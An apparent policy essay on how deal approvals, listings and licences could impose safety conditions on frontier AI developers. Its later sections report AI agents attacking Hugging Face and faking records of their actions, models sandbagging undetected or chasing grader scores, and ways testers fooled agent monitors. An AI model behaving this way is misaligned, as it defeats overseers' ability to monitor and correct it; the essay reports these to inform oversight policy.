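Most of the conditions lasted seven years. Comcast complied well with some and with others only after disputes. It continued the cheap internet programme after the requirement ended. But a Comcast executive later told The Washington Post that the company had held the programme back to offer it during the review, so the FCC may mostly have affected when the programme began.

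The FCC investigated whether Comcast had properly advertised the $49.95 service. In 2012 Comcast paid $800,000, about seven minutes of its revenue, and agreed to offer the service for another year. Bloomberg, which runs a business news channel, complained in 2011 that Comcast had not placed it near other news channels. The full commission did not settle the complaint until September 2013, when more than a third of the seven years had passed.

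The public interest test let officials ask for things that had little to do with the deal, and Comcast delivered many of them. A similarly broad test for AI could cover testing, security and the right to halt a release, but officials can also use such a test for other purposes.

In 2025 the film company Skydance needed the FCC's consent to buy Paramount, because Paramount owned CBS and its local stations. President Trump was suing Paramount over how CBS had edited an interview with his election opponent, Kamala Harris. Many lawyers thought the case was weak, but Paramount settled in early July for $16 million. The FCC approved the $8 billion deal about three weeks later by two votes to one.

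Skydance had promised the FCC that CBS would reflect a range of viewpoints, that an ombudsman would hear complaints of bias for at least two years, and that the new company would have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the president's lawsuit had nothing to do with the review. Dissenting commissioner Anna Gomez accused the agency of interfering in a newsroom's decisions.

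No public evidence proves that Paramount bought its approval with the settlement, but the test made this impossible to rule out. A company that needs consent from officials who can consider almost anything has a reason to please them in every dispute, including ones outside the review. An AI developer in that position might weaken a model's safeguards because an official disliked them, or change how a chatbot answers political questions.

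### A licence for frontier models

Proposals to license AI models predate the safety laws now in force. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed licences to deploy, and potentially to develop, frontier models as one way to enforce safety standards. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly, all of which are reasons to check a model before people can use it.

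*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full design, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. Any model that a company plans to train with more than a set amount of computing would go through these steps:

1. Before training, the company applies for a training authorization. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will develop, and proves that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
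2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release and plan experiments to test each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that sets out who may use the model, under what conditions, and what safeguards must continue.
5. After release, the regulator can order a recall if new dangers appear.

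The first step matters because a model can cause harm before release. *Certified Safe* stresses theft, because a spy who copies a model's weights gains almost everything the developer paid for, even if no customer has used the model yet. A release-only licence would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either.

This kind of licence is better timed than approval of corporate deals, because the regulator acts whenever a company trains a new model. It also covers every developer above the threshold, including those that never merge or go public. Refusing a licence stops the dangerous activity itself, whereas blocking a merger leaves both companies free to keep training.

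The main difficulty is knowing what to test. Engineers have decades of experience with how wings fail, but for AI models, someone still has to write specific requirements that would make a model safe enough to release and find experiments that reliably show whether it meets them. If no one can do this, a regulator has to choose between approving models it doesn't understand and refusing all of them. A company could also use a model internally without permission, and the computing threshold is only a rough filter.

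American drug law is a useful guide to how such a system might grow. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject a drug. Congress extended the time to 180 days and required trials of whether drugs worked only after a second disaster, involving the drug thalidomide. A review period that suits drugs could be too long for AI, since a developer might have trained its next model before officials finished reviewing the last one.

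### What governments require before a release

As of early December 2026, an American developer can release a frontier model without the federal government's permission. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days. An earlier version proposed 90 days, and the White House postponed a signing ceremony over worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims authority to create a licensing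 or permit requirement.

The voluntary review may have more force than the order's text suggests. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the public didn't know which models it covered, who could see the framework, or whether participating companies could still share their models with other governments.

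A developer that wants federal contracts or wants to avoid a fight with the president may not feel free to refuse the review. The review would then resemble the SEC's old objection to arbitration clauses, which companies obeyed although no rule required them to. But investors could learn what the SEC's staff wanted, whereas a secret test can delay a release without letting outsiders judge whether the delay made the model safer.

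In late September the White House added a second voluntary arrangement, an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Other governments have compulsory rules, but only China's work much like a licence:

| Government | Main duty around release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
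| United States (federal) | None; voluntary review of up to 30 days | None under the executive order |
| California | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report | None under SB 53 |
| European Union | Notify the European Commission of the most capable models; assess and reduce their risks | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but needn't approve it first |
| China | Pass a security assessment and register public services that could influence opinion | Officials can withhold registration |

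China's assessment mainly covers content, not catastrophic risks. The European Commission has stronger powers over catastrophic risks, but it can use those powers only after a developer has decided to go ahead.

The September Senate draft would bring the United States closer to a licensing system by letting the government block unsafe models. According to Stan, it would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have. Even under the draft, a company could release a model unless officials stepped in.

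### Amodei's plan

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more than this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks developers now need to slow down enough to manage the risks.

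Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter, summarizes the principles:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, not just when they release it.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models. The government could block a training run inside the company as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
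- A new model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, thinks the powers to block training and hold back capable models come close to "a license to train", and that this idea received too little attention. He is right that it is the largest change, because the state safety laws let a developer train any model as long as it publishes and follows its own framework.

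The November essay's proposal also goes further than what Anthropic reportedly wanted a month earlier. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in October the company gave lawmakers a draft bill that would have limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. As Parekh reads the essay, an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent risk. This matters because the model already exists by the time a danger is imminent.

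The waiting period, the most unusual part, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said Anthropic may lengthen its period, and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one.

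How much a wait would slow AI research depends on how often a company produces a much stronger model. If it does so every 120 days, a 90-day wait would keep the newest model out of AI research for three quarters of the time, and a 14-day wait for about an eighth. Someone would also need to check that the company's engineers weren't using the model early, since customers wouldn't notice if they were. The need for this check is probably the best reason to put evaluators inside the company.

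Anthropic's choice of 14 days shows why Amodei wants a law. If one company waits three months and its rivals don't, they gain three months on it. Anthropic did make one bigger sacrifice. The Straits Times reports that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. A public company could find such a delay harder to repeat if its shareholders objected.

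Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay hours after Amodei's. According to Parekh, they called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but didn't say which government body would enforce them. Without an enforcer, the proposal would depend on agreements between competitors, which competition law makes risky.

Some of the criticism comes from people who want stricter rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. But he doubts the premise that careful management can make the risks very small, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. If he's right, a regulator that licensed models meeting those standards would be approving dangerous ones.

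Another objection is that licensing protects companies that already know how to get a licence, including the one Amodei runs. An agency could reduce this problem by requiring licences only for the most capable models, but it would still rely heavily on a few large developers for the expertise to judge those models.

### Adding a change-of-control clause

Licensing frontier models would raise the question of what happens when someone buys the licensed company, which banking and nuclear law already address. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, no AI regulator had to decide whether the new owner would keep xAI's models secure or pay for enough safety staff. A change-of-control clause would have required SpaceX to show, before the deal closed, that it would do both.

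The clause would add less than it seems to for future models. If every large training run needs authorization, the regulator will examine the new owner anyway when that owner next applies to train a model. The clause would matter more for existing models, because a buyer could dismiss the people who monitor a licensed model the day after taking it over, months before applying to train another.

A licence's change-of-control clause should cover the sale of a model's weights as well as the sale of the company. A bankrupt developer's receiver might sell the weights separately, and licence obligations tied only to the company's shares would not pass to the buyer. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Inflection kept its owners but lost much of the expertise that a safety regulator would care about. A change-of-control clause would not cover a hiring deal like this, so the licence would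 also need to require the developer to keep employing qualified people.

A legislature would also have to define control. Banking law requires anyone acquiring 25 percent of a bank's voting shares to give notice, and often applies the same rule at 10 percent. Anthropic's IPO, the largest share sale in history, left its founders with a majority of votes on most matters, so a clause triggered only by a new controlling owner would probably not have covered it.

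Skydance's experience is a good reason to copy the test for transferring nuclear licences rather than the FCC's test. The regulator would ask whether the buyer could meet the safety terms already in the licence, and would have to consent if so. It would lose the chance to bargain for new promises like those California negotiated with OpenAI. But a regulator that can already set terms whenever a company trains a model has much less need to bargain during a merger. A president would also have fewer ways to use the review for other purposes.

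New York's legislature could turn the state's ownership disclosure rule into such a gate by letting officials refuse a new owner on stated grounds.

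## Which deals reach a gate, and how much bargaining power it gives

Since the start of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have secured about $526 billion in large financings. About 30 percent of that came from two stock market listings, in which the SEC could review only what the companies disclosed. The rest came from private deals, and no public authority is known to have imposed a condition on any of them.

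The table covers financings of $3 billion or more. Some amounts come from press reports, and the listing figures leave out extra shares that underwriters bought later.

| Developer | Date | Financing | $ billion | Publicly known gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jan 2023 | Microsoft investment | 10 | UK merger inquiry; no power to review |
| OpenAI | Oct 2024 | Private round | 6.6 | None |
| OpenAI | Mar–Dec 2025 | Private round led by SoftBank | 41 | None directly; part depended on charity review |
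| OpenAI | Mar 2026 | Private round | 122 | None |
| Anthropic | 2023–24 | Amazon investments | 8 | UK merger inquiry; no power to review |
| Anthropic | 2023–25 | Google investments | 3 | UK merger inquiry; no power to review |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | Private round | 3.5 | None |
| Anthropic | Sep 2025 | Private round | 13 | None |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Private round | 30 | None |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Private round | 65 | None |
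| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | Stock market listing | 81.3 | SEC; disclosure only |
| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | Private sale alongside the listing | 26 | None |
| xAI | May 2024 | Private round | 6 | None |
| xAI | Dec 2024 | Private round | 6 | None |
| xAI | Jul 2025 | Shares and debt | 10 | None |
| xAI | Jan 2026 | Private round | 20 | None |
| SpaceX | Jun 2026 | Stock market listing | 75 | SEC; disclosure only |

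OpenAI may never receive all of the $122 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion of it, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technical milestone. The $65 billion that Anthropic (2026) raised in May includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised.

Google and Meta are missing from the first table because they pay for AI mostly out of their own profits. They do appear among the main purchases, hiring deals and reorganizations of the same period:

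| Date | Deal | Reported price | Publicly known gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2023 | Google combines its two AI laboratories as Google DeepMind | None | None |
| Aug 2024 | Google licenses Character.AI's technology and hires its founders | $2.7 billion | None before closing |
| Mar 2025 | xAI buys the social network X | $33 billion in shares | None |
| Jun 2025 | Meta buys 49% of Scale AI and hires its chief executive | $14.3 billion | None |
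| Jul 2025 | OpenAI buys the device maker io Products | $6.5 billion in shares | Merger review; cleared |
| Jul 2025 | Google licenses Windsurf's technology and hires its leaders | $2.4 billion | None |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI recapitalization | No new money | Charity review; safety conditions |
| Dec 2025 | Meta buys Manus | $2 billion | Chinese investment review; sale reversed |
| Feb 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | $250 billion in shares | None |
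| Aug 2026 | SpaceX buys the coding company Cursor | $60 billion in shares | Merger review; cleared |

Of these 27 events, only OpenAI's recapitalization clearly reached a gate where officials could impose safety conditions. The recapitalization raised no money itself, but some of SoftBank's investment depended on it. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set the second payment at up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed the recapitalization by about the end of the year, and at $10 billion if it didn't. The two attorneys general therefore had indirect bargaining power over $20 billion, or about 4 percent of the money in the first table.

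The true count could be higher, because CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential and foreign investors joined several of the private rounds. China's planning agency might also have been able to attach conditions to the Manus sale instead of prohibiting it.

### Why private rounds pass without approval

A company that sells shares only to institutions and wealthy people can use an exemption from SEC registration, on the theory that such buyers can look after themselves. The company sends the SEC a short notice within 15 days of the first sale, and the SEC doesn't review the deal.

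These rounds rarely trigger merger review either. Anthropic's May round valued the company at $965 billion and sold less than 7 percent of it, split among more than 30 investors. US law exempts a purchase of up to 10 percent of a company's voting shares from merger notice if the buyer is only investing and doesn't intend to influence the business. Purchases of non-voting shares don't require notice at all.

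SEC rules require a company to publish regular reports once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, even if it never lists its shares. But employees who received their shares as pay don't count towards the 2,000, and a fund usually counts as one shareholder however many people have money in it.

Google and Meta need approval even less often. Alphabet, Google's parent, made about $91 billion of capital investments in 2025 and Meta about $72 billion, much of it for AI. When either company decides to train a larger model, no shares change hands, so no authority has a deal to review. (New data centres need building and power permits, but the officials who grant them look at land and electricity.)

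Transaction gates would therefore put the most pressure on developers that need outside money. A demanding condition could slow OpenAI or Anthropic while Google and Meta carried on. A government would need an ordinary law to bind all four.

### Ways round a gate

A large company can avoid most merger reviews by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its best people without buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, and Google did it with Character.AI that August. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia made a similar deal, reportedly for $20 billion, with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. The law firm Mintz (2026) explains that US merger notice applies when a buyer acquires "assets or stock". Hiring people doesn't count as acquiring either, and a licence generally counts as an asset only if it is exclusive. According to Barchart, Nvidia called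 its Groq deal a non-exclusive licence combined with a talent hire, and nobody filed it for merger review.

American officials have begun to question such deals. Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was checking whether they were "an attempt to get around" merger review. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) notes that an existing rule already prohibits companies from structuring a deal to avoid reporting it. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) also wrote to both agencies to object to Meta's deal with Scale AI and Google's with Windsurf. MLex (2026) reported that by June the FTC was asking the public whether its reporting rules cover enough of these deals.

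The Justice Department has gone further by sending Nvidia a formal request for information about the Groq deal, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The department could seek fines, but at the 2025 rate of $53,088 a day, a full year's violation would cost about $19 million, roughly a thousandth of the deal's reported price.

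Europe has a similar gap. Torys (2026), another law firm, writes that the European Commission encourages member states to refer hiring deals that fall below the usual thresholds. But since a 2024 court ruling, the Commission can accept a referral only from a member state that has its own power to review the deal.

An investor can also buy a large stake without taking control. Meta's 49 percent stake in Scale AI came without voting rights. SoftBank expected to own about 13 percent of OpenAI after investing $64.6 billion in total, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of which depends on milestones. British and American officials have examined several such stakes in AI developers without imposing conditions.

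Some suppliers take shares in a developer that agrees to use their chips. When Amazon announced its $50 billion investment in OpenAI, it also said OpenAI would use two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia planned in 2025 to invest in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia eventually invested $30 billion, and its chief executive said investing the full $100 billion originally planned was "probably not in the cards", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026).

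Competition lawyers worry about these arrangements because a supplier that owns part of one developer has a reason to treat that developer's rivals worse. Godoy of Reuters quoted the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth making this point about Nvidia. Regulators have asked questions but have attached no known conditions. Amazon can withhold $35 billion until OpenAI meets its terms, which gives it bargaining power over OpenAI that most public authorities lack. GeekWire found that Amazon had redacted the details of those terms in its public filing.

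Debt gets even less scrutiny, because a lender normally gets no votes and so neither merger review nor foreign investment screening usually applies. OpenAI has a credit line of about $4.7 billion, which it had not used when its March round closed, according to Converge Digest. The investor can also be the borrower. SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes a $40 billion loan, mainly to pay for OpenAI shares. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 under rules that let large listed companies register securities with immediate effect. Financial regulators have mostly asked whether lenders could lose money.

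A developer would find it hard to avoid a country's conditions by moving abroad. SpaceX's was the first American IPO with simultaneous public offerings in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Polk's *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* (2026). A developer that disliked one country's conditions could therefore sell shares in others, though avoiding the United States would mean giving up easy access to the largest stock market. Changing the state of incorporation is simpler, and SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. But leaving the United States altogether would require a developer to move its researchers and find data centres elsewhere, and American export controls could limit which chips it could use. China has responded most forcefully to companies that leave, reversing the sale of Manus.

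A company can also avoid the listing gate by waiting. In September, OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing and gave safety as a reason, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). It has kept looking for private money, but investors offered less than it hoped. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it cut its target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion. A developer that needs more money than private investors will supply has to list eventually, and any bargaining power over a listing comes from that need.

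### How much a company would concede

Suppose an authority asks for a condition that would cost the company an amount C. The company should accept if

C ≤ pV + D

Here p is the chance that refusing the condition sinks the deal, V is the value the company loses if that happens, and D is the cost of the delay that a refusal would cause.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Suppose that raising the same amount without a listing would have cost an extra 5 percent of that sum, which makes V about $4.07 billion. Suppose also that refusing the condition had a 10 percent chance of stopping the listing and would have caused no costly delay. Anthropic would then have accepted a condition costing up to about $407 million.

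The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a developer would have to commit more than 400 violations, and pay the maximum for each, to lose as much. But the result depends heavily on the two assumptions:

| Chance that refusal sinks the deal | Money 2% dearer | Money 5% dearer | Money 10% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $16 million | $41 million | $81 million |
| 10% | $163 million | $407 million | $813 million |
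| 50% | $813 million | $2.0 billion | $4.1 billion |

The SEC can't refuse a listing over safety, so the chance that it would block one to enforce a safety condition is close to zero, and a company with good lawyers would know this.

Delay can be a stronger threat than refusal. If having the $81.3 billion was worth 10 percent a year to Anthropic, each month's delay would have cost it about $680 million, more than the $407 million in the example. Delay was also the main threat in the cases of Carlyle's arbitration clause and the banks' lending agreements.

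The example also suggests limits on what an authority can get from a gate. A developer could pay for a lot of testing, security and outside monitoring with $407 million. But Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, so that is only about three days' sales. Anthropic would probably refuse a condition that kept an important model off the market for months, unless the authority could credibly threaten to block the listing altogether.

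Other deals give some idea of how large V can be. OpenAI stood to lose the $20 billion from SoftBank if the recapitalization failed. Investors in its October 2024 round could also ask for their $6.6 billion back if it didn't restructure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). OpenAI might have replaced this money on worse terms, so the funding added less than the full $26.6 billion to V. But V also included the removal of the caps on investors' profits, which was worth a great deal to OpenAI because it wanted to keep raising money.

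SpaceX would have owed Cursor $10 billion in cash if their merger had failed, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026). If the chance of failure had been 10 percent, SpaceX could have justified accepting a $1 billion condition just to avoid that payment. SpaceX had earlier described the $10 billion as payment for the two companies' work together, so it might have received something in return. Merger officials could have used this bargaining power only to protect competition.

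The model leaves out the pressure on the authority not to block a deal. An official who blocks a huge listing or merger will anger investors, banks and probably some politicians. If the company expects the official to back down, it will treat p as very low, whatever the law allows.

### After the deal closes

Once the deal closes, refusing approval can no longer stop or delay it, so p and D both fall to zero. This happened quickly at OpenAI. SoftBank had paid the rest of its money within two months of the recapitalization (SoftBank, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). Three months later, OpenAI completed a round three times as large, which is not known to have needed either state's approval.

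The company will then keep a promise if doing so costs less than the penalty for breaking it multiplied by the chance of having to pay. If officials catch and punish half of all breaches, a promise that costs $407 million to keep needs a penalty of at least $814 million. SB 53's fines are far below that, and California's memorandum with OpenAI sets no fine. The maximum fine for breaking a CFIUS agreement, which can equal the value of the deal, would be large enough in theory.

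Court orders, bad publicity and investor lawsuits can give a developer more reason to keep a promise. So can needing another approval, but a successful listing makes that need less likely. Four days after its shares began trading, SpaceX announced that it would pay for Cursor entirely in shares, which Fortune (2026) called a "supercurrency" for acquisitions. After about a year of regular reporting, a large listed company can also register new shares with immediate effect, as Meta did with its bonds. The first listing is therefore probably the last time the SEC's staff have much control over when a developer raises money.

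### Deals and model releases

The dates of approvals have had little to do with the dates on which developers released new models:

| Deal | Gate | Models released around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recapitalization, Oct 2024 to Oct 2025 | Charity review | Full version of o1 (Dec 2024), GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025), o3 (Apr 2025), GPT-5 (Aug 2025) |
| OpenAI's $122 billion round, closed Mar 2026 | None known | GPT-5.5 (late Apr 2026) |
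| Anthropic's $65 billion round, 28 May 2026 | None known | Claude Opus 4.8 (same week) |
| Anthropic listing, Jun to Nov 2026 | SEC review | Claude Fable 5 (Jun 2026) |

OpenAI released four major models while two attorneys general were reviewing it, and neither publicly tried to delay any of them. Anthropic released Fable 5, which it described as its most capable public model, about a week after submitting its draft registration statement. The SEC's staff had probably only just begun reviewing the statement by then.

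An upcoming listing may even encourage a developer to release models sooner, since an impressive new product helps sell shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* notes that once listed, companies face pressure to grow every quarter. The company also decides when to seek approval. Anthropic described its draft filing as giving it "the option to go public", and OpenAI has used the same freedom to wait.

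OpenAI's next major gate may be its stock market listing, which would come in 2027 at the earliest, at least 14 months after the recapitalization. Since the recapitalization, OpenAI has already released GPT-5.5, developed Astra and lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

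## Writing, checking and enforcing safety conditions

An authority has to write its conditions in advance, and the company may have to follow them for years. It therefore matters a great deal that the conditions are well worded and that someone can tell whether the company is complying.

### Four kinds of condition

Governance conditions specify who can stop a model. Process conditions require tests or audits at set points, and outcome conditions require the company to keep a risk below some level. Reporting conditions require it to disclose incidents and give outsiders access.

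| Kind | Sample wording | What a checker would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | "The safety committee may halt the training, internal use or release of any model." | Minutes; what evidence the committee received and when; its staff and budget |
| Process | "An independent evaluator must test each model for 20 working days before release." | The model with and without its safeguards; test logs; proof that the company released the version tested |
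| Outcome | "The company must not use or release a model unless the risk of catastrophe is very low." | Raw test results; monitoring data; security records; the company's reasoning |
| Reporting | "The company must report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours." | Logs of what AI agents did; internal messages; interviews with staff |

A company could technically meet the governance condition by giving the committee its power but not the time or staff to use it well. For example, it could send the test results the night before a launch, or appoint busy directors and hire nobody to help them. The condition should therefore also guarantee the committee its own staff and a minimum number of days to review the evidence.

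Under a process condition, the company can influence what the evaluator tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes "portfolio blindness", where an auditor checks the best-behaved product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. Developers' existing promises give them even more discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy as promising outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI's as promising it "when available and feasible". If an authority copied either phrase into a condition, the company could decide whether any outside evaluation happens.

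Testing just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the argument, but the dates support it. A model may also underperform deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra, when prompted, could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it.

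An outcome condition comes closest to what the public wants, but experts with the same evidence can disagree about whether a company has met it. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company could exploit such doubt by always choosing the more convenient reading.

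Tests can also miss the behavior a condition prohibits. Charnock and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that sought high scores from its graders. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model, even though it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Reporting conditions work only if the company notices the incident. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of internal agent traffic, yet a gap in that monitoring hid the Hugging Face attack. Outside investigators who studied the attack estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their actions.

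A reporting deadline that starts when an incident is "discovered" gives the company a reason not to look for incidents. Starting the deadline when any employee first suspects an incident would be better. California's SB 53 already requires developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A deal condition could require the full assessments.

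If an authority could get only one condition, access for outside evaluators would probably be the most useful, because officials can't enforce the others without evidence.

### How conditions go out of date

A ten-year condition like the one the FTC imposed on Omnicom would have to cover about 40 major models if OpenAI kept releasing them at the rate it did during its recapitalization review. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, its software or its users' behaviour changes.

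Safety methods can also stop working. Many developers monitor their models by reading the reasoning the models write as they work. According to Charnock and colleagues, Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes. A condition from early 2026 that required a company to read its models' reasoning could do little for safety by 2028, even if the company fully complied.

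An authority can deal with this in three ways:

| Type of term | Example | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | "Test every model for 20 working days" | Almost anyone can check it | The company keeps running obsolete tests |
| Tied to an outside standard | "Follow the current EU code of practice" | Changes without a new negotiation | Someone else can weaken the standard |
| Scheduled review | "The parties will revise the tests every year" | Can take account of new evidence | After closing, the company has little reason to accept stricter terms |

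Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. They warn that specific rules can lead companies to tick boxes. Their approach requires regulators or outside experts who can monitor developers, and most authorities that approve deals have neither. Such an authority should probably fix the terms that won't change much, such as who can halt a model and who gets access, and leave the list of tests open to revision.

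The company's own safety framework is the worst outside standard for a safety condition to rely on, because the company can rewrite it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is better. It requires signatories to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" for certain tests, but EU officials could loosen it without asking the authority that relied on it.

A review clause has to state what happens if the parties don't agree on new terms. If the old terms lapse, the company can escape them by waiting. If they continue until the authority adopts new ones, the company has a reason to help replace tests that no longer make sense. Brundage and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a safety certificate expires automatically after a material change, such as a new model version. They acknowledge that experts haven't agreed on how large a change should count.

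### What outside assessors can verify

Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, with rough costs that they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Main access | Rough cost | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
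| 2 | Several months | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

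In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be achievable by mid-year. They thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. Even the highest cost is tiny compared with the value of the deals, so a shortage of experts and access is a bigger obstacle than money.

Access has improved quickly since then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the system that monitors its AI agents. This was the first "embedded assessment" of a frontier developer, in which outsiders get access like an employee's.

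The METR employee found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who could only send questions to the finished model would have had almost no chance of finding it. Simple tricks also reliably fooled the monitors, even when the tester had warned them about the attack. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) also reports gaps found through deep access.

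Investigating the Hugging Face attack was harder. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents' computing alone cost about $400,000, as much as some complete audits at the first level. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

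As of September 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tested the controls meant to contain agents, such as isolated test environments and limits on what an agent can reach. METR's published account of its work at Anthropic doesn't mention checking whether warnings reached a responsible person in time. Both checks matter for preventing another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

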